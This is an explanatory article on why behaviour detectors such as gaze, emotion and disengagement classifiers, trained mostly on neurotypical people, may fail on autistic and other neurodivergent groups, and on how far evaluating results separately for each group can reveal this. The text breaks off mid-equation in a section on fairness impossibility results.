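# Behaviour detectors trained on neurotypical people: how they fail on other populations, and whether evaluation by subgroup shows it

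## Behaviour detectors and the ways two populations can differ

A behaviour detector is a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that uses observed behaviour to infer a state, such as attention or an emotion, or an act, such as lying or handing in an essay that a language model wrote. Developers make a detector by collecting examples of behaviour labelled with the right answers and fitting a model to reproduce those answers. The people in the examples are the source population, and the people the detector is later used on are the target population.

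A rule that works on one population can fail on another that behaves differently. Huang, Matera and Spitale (2026), in *Inclusive AI for Group Interactions*, argue that this is normal for tools that track gaze, attention and speaking turns, because developers train nearly all of them on neurotypical people, whose cognitive and social development follows the most common pattern. An obvious remedy is to report a detector's results separately for each group. Researchers disagree about how much that reveals, and most of the disagreement is about what differs between the two populations.

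### What detectors take in and what they infer

An eye-contact detector uses a camera image of a face to estimate where each eye points and how the head is turned. A classifier then decides whether the person is looking at another participant and, if so, which one. This requires little inference, because eye contact is mostly a matter of where the eyes point.

Facial emotion recognition requires a larger inference. It also takes a face as input, but its output is a word like "anger" or "surprise", which names a state rather than a behaviour such as a smile. European legislators made this distinction in recital 18 of the EU AI Act. They define an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and they exclude the mere detection of readily apparent expressions unless someone uses it for that inference. In recital 44, they warn that the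 expression of emotions varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one individual.

For a detector of machine-written text, the behaviour is the writing. The detector analyses word choice, sentence length and how predictable each word is from the words before it, then estimates the probability that a language model produced the text. Who or what wrote the text is a matter of fact, but the reader usually has no way to check it.

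### The populations

Apperly, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A transdiagnostic approach to neurodiversity in a representative population sample*, explain "neurotypical" in terms of frequency, with neurotypical people having the more frequent neurocognitive profiles and neurodivergent people the less frequent ones. "Atypical population" is also a statistical term below. It means a group whose behaviour differs on average from that of the people a detector was trained on, and implies no judgement of that group.

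Autistic people and people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) are two of the three such groups that matter most here. The World Health Organization's *Autism* (2025) describes autism as a diverse group of conditions that involve some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication, along with traits such as a focus on details or unusual reactions to sensations. About 1 in 127 people worldwide had autism in 2021, and their intellectual functioning ranges from profound impairment to superior levels. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* defines ADHD as a developmental disorder with persistent inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity. Some people have mainly inattention, while others have mainly hyperactivity and impulsivity.

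Intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD) are a looser category. Intellectual disability begins before age 18 and affects both intellectual functioning, such as learning and reasoning, and everyday social and practical skills. Developmental disabilities are a broader class of challenges that are often lifelong and can be intellectual, physical or both. The US child-health institute NICHD, in *About Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (IDDs)*, gives Down syndrome, cerebral palsy and autism as examples, and notes that the definition varies by source.

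Autism and ADHD overlap, so a dataset that records one diagnosis per person can't show who has both. Apperly and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimates that about 40% of autistic people have ADHD, and another study in which 13% of people with ADHD may meet the criteria for autism.

### From behaviour back to state

*Y* is the state or act to be detected, *X* is the behaviour that the detector takes as input, and *A* is the group a person belongs to. The running example is a disengagement detector on a teaching platform, which films learners through their webcams and flags anyone who looks away from the screen for most of a given minute. Here *X* is the learner's gaze, and *Y* is 1 if the learner has stopped following the lesson and 0 if not. The detector has to estimate P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of the state given the behaviour.

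In the world, though, mental states mostly cause the behaviour. Boredom makes the eyes wander, and anger tightens the face. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call this kind of task anticausal because the model predicts a cause from its effect. Their example is recognising handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the hand movement that produces the image, so the label causes the image that the classifier reads. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf wrote that machine-learning classifiers seemed to solve anticausal problems more often than causal ones.

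The direction matters because of an assumption that Schölkopf and colleagues call the independence of mechanism and input. The mechanism that turns a cause into an effect, P(*X* | *Y*), carries no information about how common the cause is, P(*Y*). If a dull week of lessons doubles the number of bored learners, nobody expects boredom to start looking different. But the quantity the detector needs is P(*Y* | *X*), and Bayes' rule builds that out of both parts:

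P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*X* | *Y*) P(*Y*) / P(*X*)

Double the boredom and the meaning of an averted gaze changes, even though bored people go on behaving exactly as before.

Some behaviour detectors do predict in the causal direction, and a test from medical imaging can identify them. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, propose asking whether the label could have been different if someone had edited the image before it was labelled. Retouching a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. Retouching could change a dermatologist's grading of the photograph as "suspicious", so predicting that grade is causal.

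In gaze detection, the eye-contact task is causal if annotators watch a video and mark where each person is looking, because retouching a frame would change their marks. The disengagement task is anticausal if the platform instead asks learners afterwards what the lesson was about and scores their answers, because retouching the video would not change the scores. The same webcam footage can be used for either task. Castro and colleagues point out that a model trained on labels made by eye learns to replicate the annotators, so it captures the truth behind the image only as far as the annotators judged it correctly. This also applies outside medicine. Most users of behaviour detectors still want to know the person's underlying state, so they infer cause from effect even when the detector was trained on a causal task.

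### Error rates and the base rate

Evaluators use several measures to describe a detector's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the detector identifies, here the share of disengaged learners it flags. Specificity is the share of real negatives that it correctly leaves unflagged, here the share of attentive learners it doesn't flag. Positive predictive value, which machine-learning researchers usually call precision, is the share of flagged learners who are really disengaged. A teacher who receives a flag needs this last number, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the state is really present. The base rate is a property of the population, not the detector.

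Bayes' rule gives the connection:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose the disengagement detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. (All figures for this detector are invented.) In a group of 1,000 learners, 10% of whom are disengaged, it flags 90 of the 100 disengaged learners and 45 (5%) of the 900 attentive ones. Of these 135 flags, 90 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 67%.

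Now suppose the base rate is 1%, and take 10,000 learners so that 100 are again disengaged. The detector still catches 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 attentive learners, which is 495. Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, so the share of correct flags has fallen from two-thirds to 15% even though the detector has not changed.

Plain accuracy hides this problem. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that never flags anyone is right 99% of the time. Researchers with imbalanced data therefore often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts a rare class as much as a common one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (also called sensitivity), calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The detector that never flags anyone scores zero on the disengaged class and nearly 1 on the attentive class, so its macro-F1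 is about 0.50. But macro-F1 depends on precision, so it also changes with the base rate. For the detector with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, it is 0.87 when 10% of learners are disengaged and 0.62 when 1% are.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids that dependence. Most detectors compute a score, such as the number of seconds in the minute that the gaze was off the screen, and flag a case when the score passes a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores rank cases no better than chance, and 1 means every positive scores above every negative. Because AUC compares one positive with one negative, it doesn't depend on how many of each there are.

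However, AUC does not reflect where the threshold is set. If everyone in a group, attentive or not, looked away for fifteen seconds more per minute than the learners in the training data, the ranking within the group would not change, and neither would the AUC. But many attentive members of the group would cross a threshold that the developers set for other people, so specificity would fall.

### Covariate shift, label shift and presentation shift

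The theory of how populations differ developed in machine learning as the study of dataset shift. The standard reference, the collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), came out of a 2006 NIPS workshop on learning when training and test inputs have different distributions. In it, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues define dataset shift as any case where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and testing. Their opening example is a spam filter that took a few years to build, by which time the spam may have changed.

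Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used "concept drift", "changing environments", "fracture points" and other names for the same basic idea, and defined "covariate shift" in contradictory ways. They sorted the cases by causal direction, as Schölkopf and colleagues did independently that year. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, applied the scheme to subgroups of a single population, which is the form used here.

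The scheme rests on the fact that a joint probability can be split in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*Y* | *X*) P(*X*) = P(*X* | *Y*) P(*Y*)

In each of the simple kinds of shift, one factor differs between the groups while its partner stays put.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs are distributed differently in the two groups, but a given input has the same probability of each label in both. In symbols, P(*X* | *A*) differs from group to group, while P(*Y* | *X*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *X*). This belongs to the causal direction, in which the input causes the label. Amos Storkey, who wrote the opening chapter of the 2009 book, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes the habits but not the risk that goes with any given habit. The disengagement detector would fit this pattern if looking away caused disengagement. For example, some learners might live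 in noisy homes where a sibling or a television draws their eyes off the screen, and looking away makes them lose track of the lesson. They would look away more often than other learners and be disengaged proportionately more often.

*Label shift* means that the base rate differs between groups, but each state shows in behaviour the same way: P(*Y* | *A*) differs, and P(*X* | *Y*, *A*) = P(*X* | *Y*). Storkey and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift, and Castro and colleagues call it prevalence shift. For example, if a course suits one group badly, more people in that group will stop paying attention, and they will show it in the usual way, by looking elsewhere. The fall from 67% to 15% above was due entirely to label shift.

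Under *presentation shift*, the two groups behave differently when in the same state, so P(*X* | *Y*, *A*) ≠ P(*X* | *Y*). In the simplest case, the base rate is equal in both groups. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify it as concept shift. In the example, some learners look away from the screen while they listen closely, and the detector associates that kind of gaze with disengagement.

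These three shifts can look identical in the detector's output. Suppose 10% of the learners in the training data were disengaged, so the detector flagged 13.5% of all learners in that data, and it flags 30% of a new group. Any of the three shifts can produce the 30%.

| | Training data | New group, covariate shift | New group, label shift | New group, presentation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 13.5% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
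| Really disengaged | 10% | 21% | 29% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 87% | 95% | 77% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 67% | 88% | 30% |

Under label shift, a flag is more likely to be correct in the new group than in the old one. Under presentation shift, seven in ten flags are for people who were paying attention. Under covariate shift, a flag is exactly as likely to be correct as before, even though specificity is eight percentage points lower. The flag rate alone doesn't show which type of shift has occurred.

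Real populations can combine the shifts. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time, for instance when the input determines the label with certainty. Eye contact is close to that case, but disengagement is not, because the direction of a person's gaze doesn't determine whether they are listening.

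There is some reason to take presentation shift seriously for gaze. *Altered interactive dynamics of gaze behavior during face-to-face interaction in autistic individuals* (2025) reports an experiment that tracked the eyes of both partners in a conversation. One partner was a confederate, whose gaze behaviour did not differ between the groups. Autistic participants began mutual gaze less often and broke it off more often than neurotypical participants of similar age and IQ, and these differences were larger while they were listening than while they were talking. A detector that classifies a listener's averted eyes as inattention would therefore perform worst on autistic people when they are listening.

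First-hand accounts support this. In *How do adults and teens with self-declared Autism Spectrum Disorder experience eye contact?* (2017), the strategy people described most often was looking at another part of the face, such as the nose or mouth, instead of the eyes. Garvey, Ryan and Murphy (2024), in *Deliberate and Self-Conscious Adaptation of Eye-Contact by Autistic Adults*, interviewed nine autistic adults about adjusting their eye contact on purpose. That suggests a detector could also err in the opposite direction. Someone who holds a steady gaze by deliberate effort may look attentive to it whether or not they are following, which would lower sensitivity as well as specificity. All of this evidence concerns faces, and none of the studies measured attention to a screen. The evidence makes presentation shift plausible for the disengagement detector but does not show how large the shift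 would be.

The training data may contain so few such people because of selection bias, which arises when the way a sample is gathered depends on the traits or outcomes under study. Storkey gives the example of a street survey, which tends to miss people with poor mobility because they are less likely to be walking past. He also mentions that discarding unreadable handwriting during data cleaning may remove some characters more than others. Similarly, a gaze researcher who drops every recording in which the software lost track of the eyes may exclude some people more than others. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat this kind of selection as a cause of dataset shift, not as another type of it.

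The shifts also differ in how they can be corrected. Covariate shift is the mildest. A model that has learned P(*Y* | *X*) correctly remains valid in the new group, provided the training data covered the range of behaviour that occurs there. A model too simple to fit the whole range can do better if its developers give more weight to the training examples that resemble the target group. The standard correction for label shift is to replace the old base rate with the new one in Bayes' rule, when the new rate is available, say from a survey. Castro and colleagues hold that nobody can correct presentation shift without strong assumptions about the form of the difference. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they considered the problem impossible to solve when the base rate changes as well.

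Wrongly assuming label shift can make matters worse. Storkey describes how to estimate an unknown new base rate from unlabelled data in the target population. For example, if most incoming mail is full of words typical of spam, then spam has probably become more common. An engineer who assumed label shift in the new group of learners would apply the same reasoning to the 30% flag rate. They would estimate that (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 29%, of the learners were disengaged, and conclude that 88% of the flags were right. If the true cause was presentation shift, only 30% of the flags are right. The engineer could not discover the mistake from the webcam footage alone. Someone would have to find out, for at least a sample of the group, who had actually been following the lesson.

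## The view that reporting results by group reveals the failure

Once evaluators know who in a sample was really following the lesson, they can count the detector's mistakes. In a subgroup-stratified evaluation, also called a disaggregated evaluation, they count the mistakes separately for each group. Advocates argue that one overall figure can look good while a detector fails many people in a small group. Separate figures reveal the failure, and evaluators can produce them without knowing how the detector works.

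### How an average hides a small group

An overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a version of the disengagement detector has a specificity of 90% for most learners but 60% for a group that makes up 3% of users, and 3% of the attentive users too. The overall specificity is then

0.97 × 90% + 0.03 × 60% = 89.1%

A 30-point drop in the group's specificity lowers the overall specificity by less than one point. In a test on 1,000 attentive learners, sampling error is about two points either way, so nobody would notice the change. Even if the detector flagged every attentive member of the group, overall specificity would still be 87.3%.

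The difference is large for the learners themselves. Out of 10,000 attentive learners, the detector wrongly flags 970 of the 9,700 in the majority, or one in ten, and 120 of the 300 in the small group, or four in ten.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of the same arithmetic. Its imaginary test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong is 90% accurate.

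### Gender Shades

The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The study first examined two existing benchmarks and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the US government's IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%, respectively.

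"Gender Shades" built its own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. It chose parliaments with many women, in countries at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the paper counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark.

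| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that a company could cite the overall figures as proof that its product was ready to sell. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of people in the benchmark. If Microsoft's classifier made errors at these rates on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix, its overall error rate would be about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

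Splitting the results by sex or by skin type alone would also have understated the problem. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of all women and 16.5% of all darker-skinned people, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women. It did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

The European parliaments might have published sharper photographs, which could have explained the difference in error rates. Gender Shades therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were of good and consistent quality and showed the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and made no mistakes on anyone else.

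The study's effect on industry is also a large part of its appeal to advocates. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that it had led the three companies to address the gaps. It also contributed to wider changes in the industry. One of the companies later gave up face-based systems, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments. Buolamwini and Gebru did this without access to the companies' code or training data.

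### From a single audit to a routine

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu, Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish such figures themselves. A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model, states what the model is for, and gives its results for each relevant group and combination of groups, with confidence intervals and the decision threshold. The paper cites precedents from older industries. The US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998, and crash testers adopted dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

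One of the paper's two sample cards describes a smile detector. It missed smiles more often in men than in women, and its smile labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. The card also warns against using the detector to infer emotion, because the annotators judged smiles by appearance alone.

The practice has spread unevenly since then. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST published an evaluation of commercial face recognition, with results broken down by race, sex, age and country of birth. But Barocas and colleagues wrote in 2021 that outsiders had done most of the well-known evaluations, perhaps because companies seldom disclose theirs.

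Reporting results by group is now standard in machine-learning research. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, call group-based analysis the dominant paradigm for finding bias. But researchers mostly use the groups that existing datasets happen to record. *ProME* (2026), for example, reports results on four benchmarks, which divide pictures of birds by background, celebrity faces by gender, online comments by identity group, and handwritten digits by colour. None divides people by neurological or developmental condition.

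### Carrying out the evaluation

Barocas and colleagues describe the choices that evaluators have to make, and Mitchell and colleagues list what the results should contain. Their advice, combined with ordinary statistical caution, gives a five-step procedure.

The evaluators name the groups before they see any results. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for gaps that a later study can check. They class most of the famous examples as exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation of the disengagement detector might test whether its specificity is lower for autistic learners than for others. It could also list autistic learners with ADHD as a separate group, for the same reason that Buolamwini and Gebru combined sex with skin type.

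Recruitment comes next and is usually the expensive part. A random sample of 1,000 attentive learners would contain only about 30 members of a 3% group, so evaluators have to seek out more. Existing datasets and web footage are rarely labelled with group membership, and guessing it from appearance is unreliable and ethically problematic. Evaluators who collect new data can ask people whether they belong to the group, get their consent and pay them, but the collection method can still exclude some people. Barocas and colleagues cite work by Park and others in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload the video or speech samples that would have helped a system work for them.

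The evaluators then fix the threshold, which should be the one the platform will use, such as 20 seconds of averted gaze per minute. If they chose it after seeing the results, they could pick the value that made the gap look smallest. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to state the threshold and explain why they chose it.

The evaluators report sensitivity and specificity for each group, with confidence intervals. They report both measures because a gap may appear in only one, and because the two kinds of error cause different harms. A false alarm hurts a learner who was paying attention, while a missed case means that a learner who has stopped following the lesson gets no help. If the detector raises no alarm for 60 of 100 attentive learners in the group, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 50% to 69%, far below 90%. Smaller groups would give wider intervals.

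Evaluators also have to count the recordings in which the software never found the eyes. Barocas and colleagues warn that testing face identification only on images in which a face was detected will miss any gap in detection.

Finally, the report gives the result for the worst group alongside the mean. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) does this, and weights every group equally in the mean regardless of size. For the detector in the example, the overall specificity is 89.1%, the equally weighted mean is 75% and the worst group's specificity is 60%.

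### Training for the worst group

Researchers have also trained models specifically to improve results for the worst-performing group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appeared on water and landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the usual way, to minimise average error, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

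Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ the quantity max over *g* of E[loss(θ; *x*, *y*) | group *g*]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and the loss measures how far the prediction for input *x* is from the true label *y*. The developers need to know the group of every training example, but not the group of the people they later use the model on.

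This change did not help reliably by itself. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces used here to test recognition of blond hair, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, so the training loss is close to zero even on the worst group and the new objective changes almost nothing. Stopping training early kept the network from fitting the examples perfectly, and group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3% on CelebA and 86.0% on Waterbirds. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.2%, about four points below that of the usual method.

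Later work has supported measuring results by group more than the proposed remedy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that balancing the classes and groups in the training data did as well as more elaborate methods. It also found that group labels matter most when developers choose between finished models, and much less during training. This supports reporting results by group, since choosing between models is part of evaluation.

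Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. The algorithms improved results for minority groups under some types of shift but not others, and raising worst-group accuracy could lower other measures, such as worst-case precision. Ordinary training still leaves large gaps, with worst-group accuracy ranging from 35% to 82% on nine benchmarks in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025).

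Gains in worst-group accuracy can also disappear when the minority group in the test differs from the one in the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method did very well on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 35% after such a change. Accuracy might drop similarly when a school starts using a detector whose training data included a few autistic university students.

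Choosing the wrong groups for training can make results worse. Alloula and colleagues set up datasets in which accuracy differed between two groups, but another attribute caused the errors. Training with those two groups gave worse results than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. They recommend using different groups only for correcting the errors, not for evaluation.

### The rows that nobody can fill in

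A worst-group figure is the lowest among the groups tested, so an untested group cannot lower it. Researchers on neurodivergence argue that autistic people and others whose behaviour is atypical are usually missing from both training and test data. On this view, the method is sound, but developers can't apply it to the groups for which it matters most.

The most direct evidence comes from emotion recognition. *Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) examined 26 widely used datasets of faces, voices, body movements and physiological signals, covering 1,121 people. Most of the papers that introduced the datasets did not mention including anyone with a mental health condition or disability. Three described their participants as "healthy", and another explicitly excluded people with mental disorders. The makers of one brainwave dataset had noticed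 that their technology worked less well on introverted people and people with unstable moods, and then screened such people out.

Autistic people may have taken part in a study even if the paper does not mention them. If the 1,121 people had been a random sample of the world's population, about nine would have been autistic, at the World Health Organization's rate of 1 in 127. But no one could calculate a separate error rate for nine people spread over 26 datasets with no record of who they are.

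Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, looked for reasons by studying 16 researchers, designers and engineers in the United States who worked on human-like AI, mainly robots and chatbots. Each participant completed two surveys and two interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. One interview covered a recent project. The other covered views on disability and neurodiversity, including reactions to workplace scenes in which a colleague showed traits common in autism or ADHD but was not identified as having either.

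Twelve of the 16 had not considered the specific access needs of neurodivergent users. Several had thought about other disabilities. One had added a screen reader for blind users and another had chosen colours for colour-blind users, but neither could say what neurodivergent users might need. Others had not studied neurodivergent users and guessed at their needs, for instance that they lack motivation and need extra encouragement. Six said their organisation's priorities were an obstacle to accessibility.

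The sample is small, and the team recruited it partly through its own contacts, so the proportion of 12 in 16 may not hold for the industry. The participants also made systems that imitate human behaviour, and the study did not examine their datasets. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the survey of emotion datasets that the data are missing, but it offers a plausible reason why nobody has collected them. Similar omissions occur even in research about autistic people. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) reviewed studies of robots and autism and found that most had not involved autistic people in the design.

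Advocates of reporting by group can answer that an empty row in the results table is useful information if the developer has to publish it. The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has a caveats section where developers state whether any relevant group was absent from the evaluation data. A school choosing a disengagement detector could then read that the developer had never tested it on autistic learners.

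## The view that a gap between groups does not say what is wrong

If the developer recruits enough autistic learners to fill the empty row, the disengagement detector may prove less accurate for them than for everyone else. Pfohl and colleagues argue that such a gap is hard to interpret, because even a detector that nobody could improve may give two groups different results. Two groups can also get equal results from a detector that fails them in opposite ways. Pfohl and colleagues still want evaluators to report results by group, along with an explicit assumption about what differs between the groups and a test of that assumption.

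### A gap without a fault, and a fault without a gap

Two invented versions of the disengagement detector illustrate the problem.

| | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, group A | 35% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 83.5% | 71% |
| Version 1, group B | 65% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 86.5% | 89% |
| Version 2, group A | 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 80% | 75% |
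| Version 2, group B | 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 80% | 87.5% |

Version 1 makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. But it is better at recognising disengaged learners than attentive ones, so it is more accurate where more learners are disengaged: 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.80 = 83.5% in group A, and 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 86.5% in group B. The difference in positive predictive value is larger, because that measure rises with the base rate. An evaluator might conclude that the detector misreads group A, although an attentive learner has a 20% chance of a false alarm in either group.

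Version 2 makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 learners in each group, so it is equally accurate for both. In group A, 150 of the mistakes are false alarms and 50 are missed cases. In group B, 50 are false alarms and 150 are missed cases.

Medical data contain similar conflicts. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used 22,281 chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. For Black patients, accuracy was 0.03 below average and specificity 0.05 below, but sensitivity was 0.13 above. Whether the model serves Black patients worse depends on whether false alarms or missed cases matter more.

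A result with no gap is also ambiguous. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, lists at least three situations that produce the same printed output: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

Neither version of the disengagement detector would mislead an evaluator who reports sensitivity and specificity separately. But those two measures can differ between groups even when the detector is as good as it could be.

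### Why the best possible detector performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues mostly discuss Bayes-optimal predictors, which output the true probability of the state given the input, P(*Y* | *X*). More data or better training cannot improve such a predictor unless it also gets new kinds of input. It still makes mistakes, because people who behave identically can be in different states, and it makes more mistakes in a group whose behaviour is more often ambiguous.

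For example, suppose learners fall into three classes by how much they look away. As with the noisy homes, learners who look away the same amount are equally likely to be disengaged in both groups.

| Looks away | Really disengaged | Flagged | Share of majority | Share of small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 5% | No | 70% | 20% |
| Some of the time | 60% | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| Most of the time | 95% | Yes | 10% | 20% |

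The detector flags everyone who is more likely than not to be disengaged, which is the most accurate rule given the information it has. Its accuracy is 88% in the majority and 74% in the small group, and its specificity is 89% and 43%. Specificity is low in the small group because more than half of its attentive members look away some of the time. Yet the flags are almost equally reliable, with a positive predictive value of 72% in the majority and 69% in the small group.

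Pfohl and colleagues draw each type of shift as a causal graph, in which arrows run from cause to effect. A two-headed arrow (↔) stands for an unrecorded factor, such as a noisy home, that is more common in one group and influences behaviour or the state. They don't treat group membership itself as a cause. They add *outcome shift* to covariate, label and presentation shift. In outcome shift, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, but the same input leads to the outcome at different rates. This would happen if both groups looked away equally often, but one was following the lesson in a second language and lost track of it more easily.

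They then ask which of two properties the best predictor has under each shift. *R* is the predictor's score, here its estimated probability of disengagement.

- *Sufficiency* means that a given score implies the same probability of the state in every group (*Y* is independent of *A* given *R*). A score of 0.7 is then equally strong evidence of disengagement for an autistic learner and a neurotypical one.
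- *Separation* means that people in the same state get the same distribution of scores in every group (*R* is independent of *A* given *Y*). Sensitivity and specificity are then equal across groups at any threshold.

The results below are for the best predictor that does not take the group as an input. Behaviour detectors usually lack this input, since a webcam doesn't record a diagnosis. "No" means that optimal prediction does not guarantee the property.

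| Shift | Causal graph | Sufficiency | Separation | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | *A* ↔ *X* → *Y* | Yes | No | Inputs or scores |
| Outcome | *X* → *Y* ↔ *A* | No | No | None of these |
| Label | *A* ↔ *Y* → *X* | No | Yes | True states |
| Presentation | *Y* → *X* ↔ *A* | No | No | None of these |

Under covariate shift, the behaviour carries all the information there is about the state, so knowing the group as well would add nothing and sufficiency holds. Separation fails, as in the example where specificity was 89% and 43%. Under label shift, people in the same state behave alike in both groups and therefore get similar scores, but a given score implies a higher probability in the group with the higher base rate. Under presentation shift there is no guarantee of either property. (The last column concerns a test that comes later in this section.)

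If the predictor does take the group as an input, the best one satisfies sufficiency under all four shifts, but optimal prediction no longer guarantees separation under any of them. The settings of one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations show why. Behaviour is a single number that varies around +1 for people in the state and around −1 for everyone else, in both groups. The groups are equally large, but their base rates are 50% and 10%. At a threshold of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives these results:

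| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group not an input, base rate 50% | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Group not an input, base rate 10% | 72% | 92% | 90% |
| Group an input, base rate 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Group an input, base rate 10% | 46% | 98% | 93% |

When the group is an input, the predictor requires stronger evidence to detect the state in people from the group where it is rare. Accuracy rises in both groups, but a 38-point gap in sensitivity appears between them. An evaluator who treated that gap as a failure would prefer the predictor without the group input, even though it is less accurate for both groups.

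Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that ordinary training leads towards sufficiency. The smaller a predictor's excess error over the best predictor that uses both the inputs and the group, the less it can violate sufficiency. With squared error, the average violation is at most four times the square root of the excess, so an excess of 0.0001 allows an average violation of at most four percentage points. When base rates differ between groups and the inputs leave some uncertainty about the outcome, a predictor close to the best one must also violate separation.

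### The impossibility results

Earlier proofs had shown that the two kinds of equality conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: scores match the true probabilities within each group, people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups. The paper proves that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if one of these is close to true.

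The background was a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that makes the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an equation connects the two findings. For a base rate *p*,

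false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

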